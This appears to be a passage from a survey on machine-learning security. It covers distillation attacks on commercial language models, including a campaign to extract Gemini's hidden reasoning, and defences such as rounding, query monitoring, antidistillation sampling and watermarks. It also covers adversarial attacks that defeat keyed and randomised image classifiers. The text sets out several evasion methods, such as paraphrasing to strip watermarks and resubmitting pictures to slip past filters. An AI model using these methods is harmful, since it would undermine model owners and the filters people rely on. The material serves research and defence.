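A company can acquire a rival model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller versions. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research that achieved performance similar to GPT-3.5's with few resources.

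Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation and suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's researchers later said, in the peer review of their *Nature* paper on the model R1, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They added that the web pages used to train its base model would have included some text written by AI.

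Anthropic made more detailed accusations in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the questions focused on Claude's most distinctive strengths, such as reasoning, programming and using software tools. The number of exchanges does not show how much they improved the student models, since those models can also learn such skills from other data.

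A student model can acquire its teacher's skill without reliably predicting the teacher's individual answers, since two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. This doesn't matter to a company that wants a competing product, but an attacker looking for the teacher's mistakes would have to train the student on the kinds of input where those mistakes occur.

Even so, a distilled student might be a useful substitute for preparing attacks. MetaMind's network misclassified most of the images prepared on a substitute that was poor at recognising digits. Many of the jailbreaks in the last section also worked on separately trained models. These results concern small models, and a student's value for attacking a large commercial model depends on how much of the teacher's refusal behaviour it has learned.

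### Reporting less

The simplest defence against equation-solving is to report less precise probabilities. In the loan example, rounding to two decimal places changes the third answer from 0.0180 to 0.02, which changes the attacker's estimate of *w*<sub>2</sub> from −3 to about −2.9. The copy is no longer exact, but it will still give the same verdict on most applicants.

Tramèr and colleagues found much the same in their tests. Rounding scores to four or five decimals had no effect on attacks against logistic models with several classes. Rounding to two or three weakened the attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks that used only labels. Rounding protected decision trees more, since it gives many leaves the same score. Rounding to three or four decimals severely disrupted the attack on most of the classification trees.

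A service can also withhold probabilities altogether. The attacker can then use the method that Lowd and Meek devised for linear spam filters, which took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation-solving. The attacker can use fewer queries by training a copy, querying the inputs about which the copy is least certain, and retraining it. This reached 99 per cent agreement with 827 queries. For the small neural networks, about 108,000 queries gave 99.2 per cent agreement on test data.

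Withholding probabilities thus makes copying more expensive but does not prevent it. It can also hurt honest customers. For example, a bank that wants a human to review borderline applications cannot identify them from labels alone.

Protecting the privacy of the training data does not stop attackers from copying the model either. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a learner that sets every weight to zero regardless of its training data. The resulting model reveals nothing about anyone in the data, but an attacker can recover its weights immediately.

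### Watching the queries

A service might look for customers whose queries resemble an attack. Papernot and colleagues expected this to be difficult, because accomplices can divide the queries among their accounts. The thousands of accounts in Anthropic's report suggest that large-scale copiers divide their queries this way. Anthropic identified the campaigns only after millions of exchanges.

Many monitoring schemes rely on an attacker's inputs looking unusual, as random or artificial pictures would. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, consider this assumption increasingly unreliable. Large models train on varied public data, and attackers can collect similar data, so their queries may look like anyone else's. For example, a programmer who wants help with a thousand coding problems can send the same text as someone collecting the answers to copy the model.

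Stricter monitoring therefore catches more innocent customers. It also requires the company to examine what customers write, and may require customers to prove who they are.

### Answers that are harder to learn from

Cheng and colleagues instead alter the model so that its answers stay useful but make poor training material. During training, the defender simulates an attacker who trains a copy. The defended model *d* then has two goals, which are to stay close to the original model *f* on ordinary inputs and to stay far from the simulated copy *s* on inputs the attacker might send:

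$$\min_d \max_s \Bigl[\,\text{difference}(f, d) - \lambda \cdot \text{difference}(s, d)\Bigr]$$

The copy *s* is trained to minimise its difference from *d*, while the defended model is trained to keep that difference large. λ sets how much accuracy the defender is willing to risk for a larger difference. Since the defender does not know the attacker's queries, the simulation uses cropped, flipped and recoloured versions of the training pictures.

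MISLEADER trains several such models with different architectures and averages their probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues suggested in 2016 that such an ensemble might be harder to copy, but did not test it. Cheng and colleagues report that their ensemble resisted copying across several datasets and types of attack while remaining accurate for ordinary users. However, it changes the answers customers receive, and the company must run several models for every query. The ensemble is also a fixed function, unlike the switching filters in an earlier section, so an attacker can keep collecting its answers. A real attacker whose inputs differ from the simulated ones might do better than the tests suggest.

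*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. A model that solves a mathematical problem writes out its reasoning, which is useful for training a student model. At each step, several next tokens may be acceptable, and the method shifts the choice towards those that would make a student worse if it trained on them.

To find these tokens, the defender uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. The defender calculates in advance which change to the stand-in's weights would harm its performance most quickly, then makes two copies, one with its weights moved slightly in that direction and one with them moved slightly in the opposite direction. The defender compares the probabilities the two copies give each token to see which tokens would push a student in the harmful direction. This requires two runs of the small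 model for every token generated.

In tests on mathematical problems, students learned less from the altered reasoning than from ordinary reasoning. They also learned less from it than from text the teacher produced by choosing its tokens more randomly, when both methods reduced the teacher's accuracy by the same amount. The altered reasoning was also harder for honest customers to follow. The tests used fairly small models, and a copier could try to filter or rewrite the reasoning before training on it.

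### Hiding the reasoning

Companies can also withhold a model's reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning and hid the full text. It cited competitive advantage as one reason and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. Users who see only a summary find it harder to check where an answer went wrong, and they still pay for the hidden tokens.

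Copiers evidently want a model's full reasoning. In February 2026, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get Gemini to reveal its full reasoning, and said its systems recognised the attack as it happened. Even when the reasoning is hidden, a student model can still learn from the final answers. These may be enough for tasks where a developer can check answers automatically and train on the correct ones.

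### Watermarks

A watermark can help to prove that a model was copied, although it does not make copying harder. In one well-known scheme, a secret key and the preceding text determine how the vocabulary is divided into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours the "green" half. Readers do not notice this bias, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about seven. The chance of 140 or more being green by coincidence is less than one in ten million.

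A student that trains on watermarked text picks up some of the same preference. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, detected this with a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000 when only 5 per cent of the student's training text carried the watermark.

A copier can weaken the evidence by first rewriting the text, such as by swapping words, paraphrasing, or translating it into another language and back (Wang and Luan, 2026, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*). The watermark can slightly reduce the quality of the text that honest users receive, especially where few wordings are acceptable, as in computer code.

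Even a clear result may not show who did the copying, because customers publish the models' answers, and a developer that trains on public web pages will collect watermarked text without ever querying the model. To show deliberate copying, the owner would also need records that connect the developer to the queries.

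## Image classifiers trained under a secret key

The altered digits that MetaMind's network misread in the last section are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. The changes can be too faint for people to notice. In one example from *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020), a network correctly labelled a photograph a tabby cat with a probability of 48 per cent. After a little noise was added, it labelled the photograph a mosquito net with a probability of 99.99 per cent.

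An attacker who has the network can calculate how each colour value in a picture affects the answer, then shift every value slightly in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. Suppose a simple network multiplies each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. In most tests, the attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the scale. Shifting all the values by that amount still moves the total by 0.96, as much as moving 96 values from one end of the scale to the other.

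The attacker needs the exact network for this calculation, or one that behaves similarly. Some researchers therefore scramble every picture with a secret key before it reaches the network, both in training and in use. An attacker without the key cannot run the same calculation, and a change that looks harmful in the original picture may have no effect after scrambling. The key stays the same for every picture, whereas the classifiers in the next section draw new random numbers for each prediction.

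### Shuffling whole pictures

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, based this defence on Kerckhoffs' principle. They assume the attacker knows the network's design and training data and can see its outputs, but does not know the key or see the shuffled pictures. The key is a random reordering of the pixels. A shuffled picture of a shirt looks like static to a person, but the reordering is the same for every picture, so a network can still learn which patterns belong to shirts.

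They tested the defence on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, the clothing pictures from an earlier section. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019) added the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each system classified correctly. The attacks use a method by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change to a picture that will fool a network.

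| Pictures | System | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No key | 99 | 0 |
| Digits | Shuffled pixels | 97 | 85–91 |
| Clothing | No key | 92.5 | 0 |
| Clothing | Shuffled pixels | 88.5 | 87–88 |
| Photographs | No key | 79 | 0 |
| Photographs | Shuffled pixels | 53 | 52–53 |
| Photographs | Shuffled pixels, 25 networks | 61 | 60–61 |
| Photographs | Reversed wave patterns, 15 networks | 81 | 77–79 |

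Shuffling reduced accuracy only slightly on digits and clothing but by 26 points on photographs, because it destroys the relationships between neighbouring pixels. Adding up the outputs of 25 networks with different keys recovered only eight of these points.

Reversing wave patterns does less damage to a picture. Any picture is a sum of such patterns, with broad ones forming the overall shapes and fine ones forming the details. The key reverses only some of the finer patterns, swapping their light and dark parts, so the picture looks noisy but its objects remain recognisable.

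These tests are little help in judging the value of the key. Taran and colleagues computed the altered pictures on an ordinary network, and a change that only just fools one network often fails on another. A cruder attack in the 2018 paper, which did not look for the smallest change, reduced accuracy further, to 82 per cent on the digits and 72.5 per cent on the clothing. The 2019 paper also tested a version that deleted the finer wave patterns instead of reversing them. It always deleted the same ones, so it had no secret. Yet three such networks classified 73 to 77 per cent of the attacked photographs correctly, compared with 74 to 78 per cent for three networks with secret keys.

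### Scrambling small squares

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, kept more of each picture's structure by cutting the picture into small squares and reordering the colour values within every square in the same secret way. The network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs fell as the squares grew, from 94 per cent with squares of 2 by 2 pixels to 92 per cent with 4 by 4 and 74 per cent with 16 by 16.

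Their paper on block-wise transformation added two alternatives to shuffling. In bit flipping, the key determines which half of the values in a square are replaced with their opposites on the scale from 0 to 255, so 30 becomes 225. In the encryption version, the key also determines which half of the values change, but a cipher turns each into a number between 0 and 999. The results for consecutive values are unrelated, so 30 might become 712 while 31 becomes 58.

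AprilPyone and Kiya tried several attacks that do not require the correct key:

- **One guessed key.** The attacker runs the usual calculation with a guessed key in place of the real one.
- **Thirty guessed keys.** The attacker adds up the results for 30 keys, to find a change that works under many of them.
- **Substitute.** The attacker trains a new network under a different key and prepares the altered pictures on it.
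- **Tuned key.** The attacker has stolen the network's weights. Starting from a random key, the attacker swaps two of its entries and keeps the swap if the network then recognises more pictures.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 4-by-4 squares. The attack columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Scrambling | Accuracy, unaltered | One guessed key | Thirty guessed keys | Substitute | Tuned key |
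|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 91.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Bit flipping | 93.4 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 77.8 |
| Encryption | 92.3 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 3.3 |

An ordinary network classified 95.5 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and the standard attack succeeded against it every time. On ImageNet's larger photographs, the keyed networks were right about 72 per cent of the time, and an ordinary network 73.7 per cent. Attacks using one guessed key succeeded in 4 to 7 per cent of cases.

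The tuned key defeated bit flipping because even a partly correct key helps the network recognise pictures. The attacker can therefore improve a guess step by step, as with the keys of the intrusion detectors. The other two methods resisted this attack, though AprilPyone and Kiya stopped it after ten rounds of swaps.

### Why the number of keys matters little

A 4-by-4 square with one grey value per pixel has 16 values, which have 16! possible orders (16 × 15 × … × 1, or about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>). An attacker who tested a million orders a second would need about eight months to try them all. A colour square has 48 values, and 48! is about 10<sup>61</sup>, far too many to try. In practice a program generates the order from a seed, so there are no more keys than seeds.

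However, as with the web monitor, the attacker only needs a change that works under most keys, not the key itself. Bit flipping shows that having more keys need not make an attack harder. With 4-by-4 squares, it has about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> keys, and an attack with one guessed key succeeded 4.6 per cent of the time. With 16-by-16 squares, it has more than 10<sup>229</sup> keys, but the same attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

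An attacker may not even have to guess the key. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* (Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya, 2022) took attacks prepared on a ResNet18 without a key and tried them on keyed networks of the same type. The table shows the percentage of pictures that also fooled the keyed network, for the most successful of four attack methods.

| Scrambling | 4-by-4 squares | 16-by-16 squares |
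|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 99 | 56 |
| Bit flipping | 99 | 88 |
| Encryption | 82 | 24 |

The same attack fooled an ordinary VGG16 network only 54 per cent of the time. It fooled an ordinary vision transformer, which has a different architecture that processes a picture as a series of patches, 32 per cent of the time. Most of these keys therefore protected the network less than changing its architecture would have.

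Tanaka and colleagues nevertheless concluded that keys make attacks harder to transfer. One of their results supports this: an attack prepared on a network with 4-by-4 shuffling fooled a network with a different shuffling key only 26 per cent of the time. But an attacker can choose which network to prepare the attack on, and an ordinary network works better and is easier to get.

The 99 per cent figure for shuffling probably exaggerates its weakness, because Tanaka and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 224 pixels across before scrambling them. Each 4-by-4 square was therefore smaller than one original pixel, and shuffling within it mixed up the colours but left the shapes almost intact.

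### Attackers who see the answers

In their first tests, AprilPyone and Kiya assumed that attackers could not see the network's answers under the correct key. But a company that sells access to a classifier scrambles its customers' pictures itself, so any customer can see these answers. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-Based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, therefore tested attacks in which someone submits slightly altered pictures and uses the reported probabilities to work out which changes push the network towards a wrong answer. Three such attacks succeeded about 99 per cent of the time or more, both against shuffling in 4-by-4 squares and against the whole-picture shuffling by Taran and colleagues.

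One proposed defence is a vote among nine networks with different keys. One network shuffles 16-by-16 squares and supplies the probabilities that customers see. The other eight shuffle 2-by-2 squares, and the majority of all nine determines the label. This system classified 95.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and the most successful attack fooled it 8.9 per cent of the time. When all nine networks used 2-by-2 squares, that attack succeeded 58 per cent of the time.

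Much of the protection thus seems to come from showing customers probabilities from a network that differs from the rest. An attacker who optimises against that network may change its vote without changing the majority vote. AprilPyone and Kiya did not test an attacker who uses only the final labels, as some of the attacks in the last section do.

### Keys for every device

If the owner of many phones or cars gave each its own key, an attacker who took one apart could study its network but might not be able to use the results against the others. Training a network from scratch for every key would take a lot of computation, so MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, started from an existing vision transformer and retrained it on shuffled ImageNet pictures.

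They compared full retraining, which adjusts all the weights, with LoRA, which trains less than 2 per cent as many weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when attackers could change each colour value by at most 4/255, half the usual limit. Attackers prepared their pictures on either the original transformer or a substitute retrained with a guessed key.

| Retraining | Squares | Unaltered | Attack from the original transformer | Attack from a substitute |
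|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 by 4 | 83.4 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| Full | 16 by 16 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| LoRA | 4 by 4 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 51.6 |
| LoRA | 16 by 16 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 0.7 |

The fully retrained networks lost only a few points of accuracy. The networks fine-tuned with LoRA resisted attacks made using the original transformer, but attacks made using a substitute with the wrong key defeated them almost completely when the squares were large. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA does not fully learn the particular shuffling. If so, networks with different keys would end up much alike.

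Neither test included customers' queries. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) combines several keyed transformers in a random ensemble and examines what happens when some of the keys leak.

### Replacing the secret step

The designers of these defences, or their close colleagues, ran nearly all of the tests so far. An independent test came from DeepMind, where Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke block shuffling completely without looking for the key. Their attacker has the trained network's weights and the public training pictures, and proceeds as follows:

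1. Keep the stolen weights fixed.
2. Put a new, trainable step in front of the network, in place of the secret shuffling.
3. Train only this new step, until the network gives the right labels for ordinary pictures.
4. Calculate harmful changes through the new step and the network together, then use the altered pictures on the real system.

The new step only has to turn ordinary pictures into something the network recognises, which the attacker can check with the public labels. It does not have to imitate the shuffling. The network with block shuffling correctly classified 97 per cent of unaltered pictures and none of the attacked ones. Under another common limit, on the total size of the change, the network had still classified 69 per cent of pictures correctly after earlier attacks. The new attack reduced this to zero as well.

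Keeping the weights secret would prevent this attack. But AprilPyone and Kiya explicitly allowed for stolen weights, and a manufacturer that puts the network in millions of phones can hardly rule out theft.

Rusu and colleagues also designed a keyed defence called LINAC. For every picture, it trains a small network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. A secret 64-bit seed determines its starting weights and the order in which it trains on the pixels. The classifier receives the numbers from the small network's middle layer instead of the colours. Encoding a picture this way takes about as much computing as running a large image classifier.

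With the correct key, the LINAC classifier was right on 93 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. With 100,000 random keys, its accuracy averaged about 30 per cent and never exceeded 57 per cent, so guessing keys did not give the attacker a useful substitute for the classifier. Substitutes trained under ten wrong keys helped the attacker little more, and attacks using them left the classifier's accuracy at 76 per cent. But combining attacks from 23 networks, including ordinary ones, reduced it to 37 per cent, and replacing the secret step reduced it to 35 per cent. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that LINAC is secure, only that it hinders the attacks they tried.

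### A hidden code for the classes

In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) hid what the networks learn to distinguish and left the images unchanged. They aimed for a defence with a proof, and their design uses *M* classifiers that each output only 0 or 1.

1. For each classifier, flip a coin for every class to decide whether the right answer for that class is 0 or 1. One classifier might learn to answer 1 for cats, ships and frogs, and 0 for everything else.
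2. Record the coin flips in a secret table with one row per class. The row is the class's code.
3. To classify a picture, collect the *M* answers and find the class with the closest code. If fewer than *rM* answers differ from that code, give the class as the label. Otherwise abstain.

Here is a small example with eight classifiers, three of whose classes appear in the table:

| Class | Code |
|---|---|
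| Cat | 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Dog | 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 |
| Ship | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |

If *r* is 0.25, at most one answer may differ from the code. A picture of a cat still gets the right label if one classifier is wrong about it. The codes for cat and dog differ in four places, so an attacker who wants the label "dog" has to change at least three of those four answers and leave nearly all the others unchanged. Changing only two makes the system abstain. The attacker does not know which classifiers give those four answers.

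The proof considers a single random classifier that gives cats and dogs different answers and assigns the other *N* − 2 classes by coin flips. It assumes that any change the attacker makes to a picture of a cat leaves the answer the same for at least a share δ of the possible coin flips. For every positive number *c*, δ must be at least 1/*N*<sup>c</sup> once *N* is large enough. The attacker may know the training data and method, but must choose the change before the coins are flipped.

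Shi and colleagues then show that attacking the whole system would mean violating this assumption. Their theorem considers an attacker who sends *Q* queries, all chosen in advance, and then finds a change that fools the system with a probability above ε. The change must also fool a single random classifier, with a failure rate of

$$\delta < 2\left(r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2M}}\right)$$

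The theorem allows for a small chance that this does not hold, which shrinks exponentially as *M* grows. If *r* is below δ/2, rearranging the formula gives an upper limit on the attacker's success:

$$\varepsilon < \exp\left(-2M\left(\frac{\delta}{2} - r\right)^2\right)$$

The limit follows from how many answers differ from the target's code. For half of the classifiers on average, cat and dog have the same answer, so the attacker does not need to change it. For the other half, the attacker fails to change the answer with probability at least δ. Each answer therefore differs from the code for "dog" with probability at least δ/2.

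With *M* = 200 and δ = 0.3, at least 30 answers will differ on average. With *r* = 0.05, the attacker needs fewer than ten to differ. The attacker's chance of getting one chosen wrong label is therefore at most exp(−2 × 200 × (0.15 − 0.05)²) = exp(−4), or about 0.018. With ten classes, an attacker who would accept any of the nine wrong labels has at most nine times that chance, or about 16 per cent. These limits can be far above the actual probabilities, though. If 200 answers each had an independent 15 per cent chance of differing, fewer than ten would differ only about twice in a million attempts.

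Raising *r* to 0.10 increases the limit from 0.018 to 0.37. But *r* has to exceed the error rate of the individual classifiers, or the system will abstain on too many ordinary pictures. More accurate classifiers allow a smaller *r* and so make this defence stronger, whereas they made switching between spam filters less useful. The defence does not combine well with training on adversarial examples, because that usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary pictures.

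### How far the proof reaches

To test the assumption, Shi and colleagues trained 40 random classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with pictures prepared on an ordinary network. For most pairs of classes, the attack failed often enough for the assumption to hold. Frogs were the exception, because the attack could alter many pictures of other things so that most of the classifiers treated them as frogs. The researchers suggest that frogs look so distinctive that a network builds something like a frog detector whichever other classes share the frog's answer.

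They also attacked the full system with the substitute method of Papernot and colleagues, using ten rounds of queries. The system resisted well when *r* was low. In these tests, they counted abstaining as a success for the defender. That is reasonable if a person can check the doubtful cases, but an attacker who wants a self-driving car to stop recognising road signs might be satisfied with an abstention.

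The theorem covers only attackers who send all their queries in one round, and so cannot use one answer to choose the next query. Attacks that choose queries in this way typically need at least 10,000 of them, according to Shi and colleagues, but many services would allow that many. The attacker could bring a picture close to the threshold for abstaining and then test one change at a time, as in the attacks on the keyed intrusion detectors.

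Even for a single round, the proof seems to have a gap. It needs to show that the result of a query almost never depends on one classifier. It calculates the chance of this as if the *M* answers were unrelated to the codes, but for any recognisable picture the answers closely match one code. Suppose that each of 200 classifiers has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about a picture, and *r* is 0.05. The chance that exactly ten are wrong, which puts the picture right at the threshold, is then about 13 per cent. The proof's calculation gives less than one in 10<sup>40</sup>. The limit of 0.018 still holds for an attacker who makes no queries.

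### Attackers with limited time

All of these defences leave adversarial examples in place and only try to make them hard to find. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that this can work in principle. They showed that for some learning tasks, an attacker with unlimited computing power would find harmful small changes, but no efficient attacker could do so without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption.

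Digital signatures show how this is possible. Suppose a camera attached to every photograph a signature, which is a long number that only the camera's secret key can produce but anyone can check. A classifier could then reject every photograph without a valid signature. A valid signature for an altered photograph would exist, but an attacker would take far too long to find it by trying every possible number.

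Ordinary photographs carry no signatures, and Rusu and colleagues noted in 2022 that building such a classifier for ordinary image recognition remained an open problem. Their attack on block shuffling also shows that using an encryption technique is not enough to make a classifier secure. Anyone who fools the classifier for signed photographs must have forged a signature, which cryptographers have good reason to think is infeasible. Nobody has shown that fooling a network with block shuffling requires solving any hard problem, and the attack with a replacement step did not have to solve one.

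A defender with limited computing power can try to detect altered inputs, as the system with hidden codes does when it abstains, or to mitigate them by giving a correct answer anyway. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, proved that for classification, a defender who can do one can also do the other. This is not true of models that generate text or pictures, for which one input can have many acceptable outputs. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed generative tasks in which a defender can mitigate attacks but cannot detect them.

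## Classifiers that draw fresh randomness for every prediction

Some defenders draw new random numbers for every prediction, unlike the owners of the keyed classifiers in the last section. They reason that even an attacker with an exact copy of the network cannot know how the system will process the next picture, and that a change tuned to one set of random numbers may have no effect under another.

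### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence that randomly alters each picture before the network classifies it. The program first resizes the picture, originally 299 pixels across, to a random size of up to 330 pixels. It then places the result at a random position in a 331-by-331-pixel frame and fills the rest with zeros. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position, and the network needs no retraining.

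The designers expected the defence to work best against attacks that refine a change over many small steps, because such a change fits one network so closely that moving the picture slightly may spoil it. In one test, the picture could take only four positions, and the designers prepared changes that worked in three of them. The network still classified 70 per cent of the pictures correctly in the fourth position.

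The table shows how often one ImageNet classifier was right under attack. It covers only pictures that the network classified correctly without the defence.

| The attacker prepares the change for | Carlini and Wagner's attack | One large step |
|---|---|---|
| The network without the defence | 96.9% | 52.4% |
| One pattern | 97.4% | 51.8% |
| 21 patterns at once | 62.9% | 32.8% |

Without the defence, Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to zero. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the strongest attacker would prepare for all 12,528 patterns, but called this "computationally impossible". They also combined the defence with a network trained on adversarial examples and entered the combination in a 2017 competition, where it came second of 107 entries. It classified 92 per cent of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the network alone.

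### Averaging over the random numbers

An attacker can target the classifier's average behaviour instead of preparing for every pattern. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) defeated the defence this way in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, using a method called expectation over transformation.

Suppose a classifier picks one of three patterns at random, and the right label leads the wrong one by two points under each. The attacker is considering two changes to the picture:

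| Change | Effect on the lead, pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| B | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

An attacker who looks only at pattern 1 chooses change A, which works a third of the time, while one who looks at the average chooses change B, which always works.

For a real network, let *f*(*t*(*x*)) be the score of the wrong label after the random transformation *t* of the picture *x*. The attacker needs the gradient, which is the direction of change in *x* that raises this score fastest. The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from *m* random transformations:

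$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla f(t_j(x))$$

The attacker moves the picture slightly in this direction, draws *m* new transformations and repeats. A small sample is enough because most of the 12,528 patterns have similar effects.

Athalye and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the network, its weights and the defence, but not the random draws. By changing each colour value by at most about 3 per cent of the scale, they reduced accuracy from the 32.8 per cent in Xie and colleagues' strongest test to zero. Every attack produced the wrong label they had chosen, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten tries. Accuracy also fell to zero when they used the same method on a network that randomly switches off some of its units.

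Attacks can succeed even without averaging over several random draws at each step. The earlier attack on random resizing used 1,000 steps with 30 transformations each, or 30,000 gradient calculations. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack on the same defence that succeeded every time with 200 steps and one transformation per step. On four other randomised defences, attacks without averaging succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time. Each step uses a different random draw, so taking many small steps already averages over the randomness.

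### A barrage of transformations

One response was to use much more randomness. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combined many weak defences into one, called BaRT. It applies up to ten of 25 kinds of transformation, such as adding noise or reducing the number of colours, to each picture in random order. The designers could defeat each transformation individually, but hoped that no single change to a picture would still fool the classifier after every combination.

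NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, written by members of the team that designed the defence, reports 36 per cent accuracy under attack on ImageNet. They compared it with an earlier defence, a network trained on adversarial examples, which managed 1.5 per cent, and so claimed a 24-fold improvement. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 76 to 65 per cent. The designers' attacks, which included averaging over up to 40 random draws per step, took almost a year of computing time on a powerful GPU machine. They compared the defence to cryptography, where a system can be possible to break as long as breaking it is impractical.

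The attacks took a lot of computation but were not very effective. Some of the transformations have no usable gradient, so the designers had trained small neural networks to imitate them and used the networks' gradients instead. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that these imitations were poor. In an imitation, a pixel could affect only pixels up to 11 places away, whereas cropping can move a pixel much further.

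Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT for ten ImageNet classes, where it classified 88 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. The original attack reduced its accuracy to 52 per cent. An attack that ignored the transformations when calculating gradients reduced it to 36 per cent, and one that used exact gradients wherever they existed reduced it to 25 per cent.

They then built the strongest defence of this kind they could by automatically tuning 33 transformations that all have exact gradients. An attack using standard averaging left the defence's accuracy at 71 per cent, but an improved attack reduced it to 6 per cent. On the smaller photographs of CIFAR-10, the same two attacks left accuracy at 34 and 30 per cent.

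Gao and colleagues identified a more basic problem. Random transformations confuse the classifier as well as the attacker, so defenders train it to ignore them, and a classifier that ignores them completely behaves as if the defence were not there. They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. One class is centred on −1 and the other on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier looks only at the sign. The defender adds random noise with an average of 1, and the attacker can shift each input by a fixed amount. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift inputs by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

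| Classifier | Right without attack | Of these, still right under attack | Right under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority of many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The middle column is the robustness measure that Gao and colleagues use, and it falls as the classifier learns to cope with the noise. The last column shows that the noise never helps in this example if we count all inputs. The noise seems to help only because the noisy classifier already gets many of the vulnerable inputs wrong without an attack.

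### Submitting the same picture again

A randomised classifier also gives an attacker more than one chance. If it labels a picture correctly with probability *p*, it does so in *N* independent tries with probability

$$p^N$$

With *p* = 0.98 and *N* = 50, this is about 0.36, so someone who uploads the same forbidden picture 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting it past the filter at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compares this with a classifier that draws its random numbers once and then reuses them. That classifier has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong about the picture, but it gives the same answer all 50 times.

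Reusing the numbers is therefore safer on average, but not for every picture, because an unlucky draw makes the classifier permanently wrong about that picture. Reuse also protects only against an attacker who submits the same picture repeatedly. An attacker with 50 different pictures, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being misclassified, has the same 64 per cent chance of getting at least one misclassified by either classifier.

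This attacker sees only labels and needs no knowledge of the network. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, viewed randomness more favourably, partly because they excluded such attackers. They allowed only one attempt per original picture, since they considered resubmitting a trivially modified version an artificial way to raise the success rate. They found that randomness helped against attackers who did not know the defence. Attackers who knew everything about it still succeeded, but needed more steps or larger changes. The one-attempt limit is less realistic for an upload filter, which may allow hundreds of attempts, than for a border check, where a guard would notice a traveller trying the same passport photograph 50 times.

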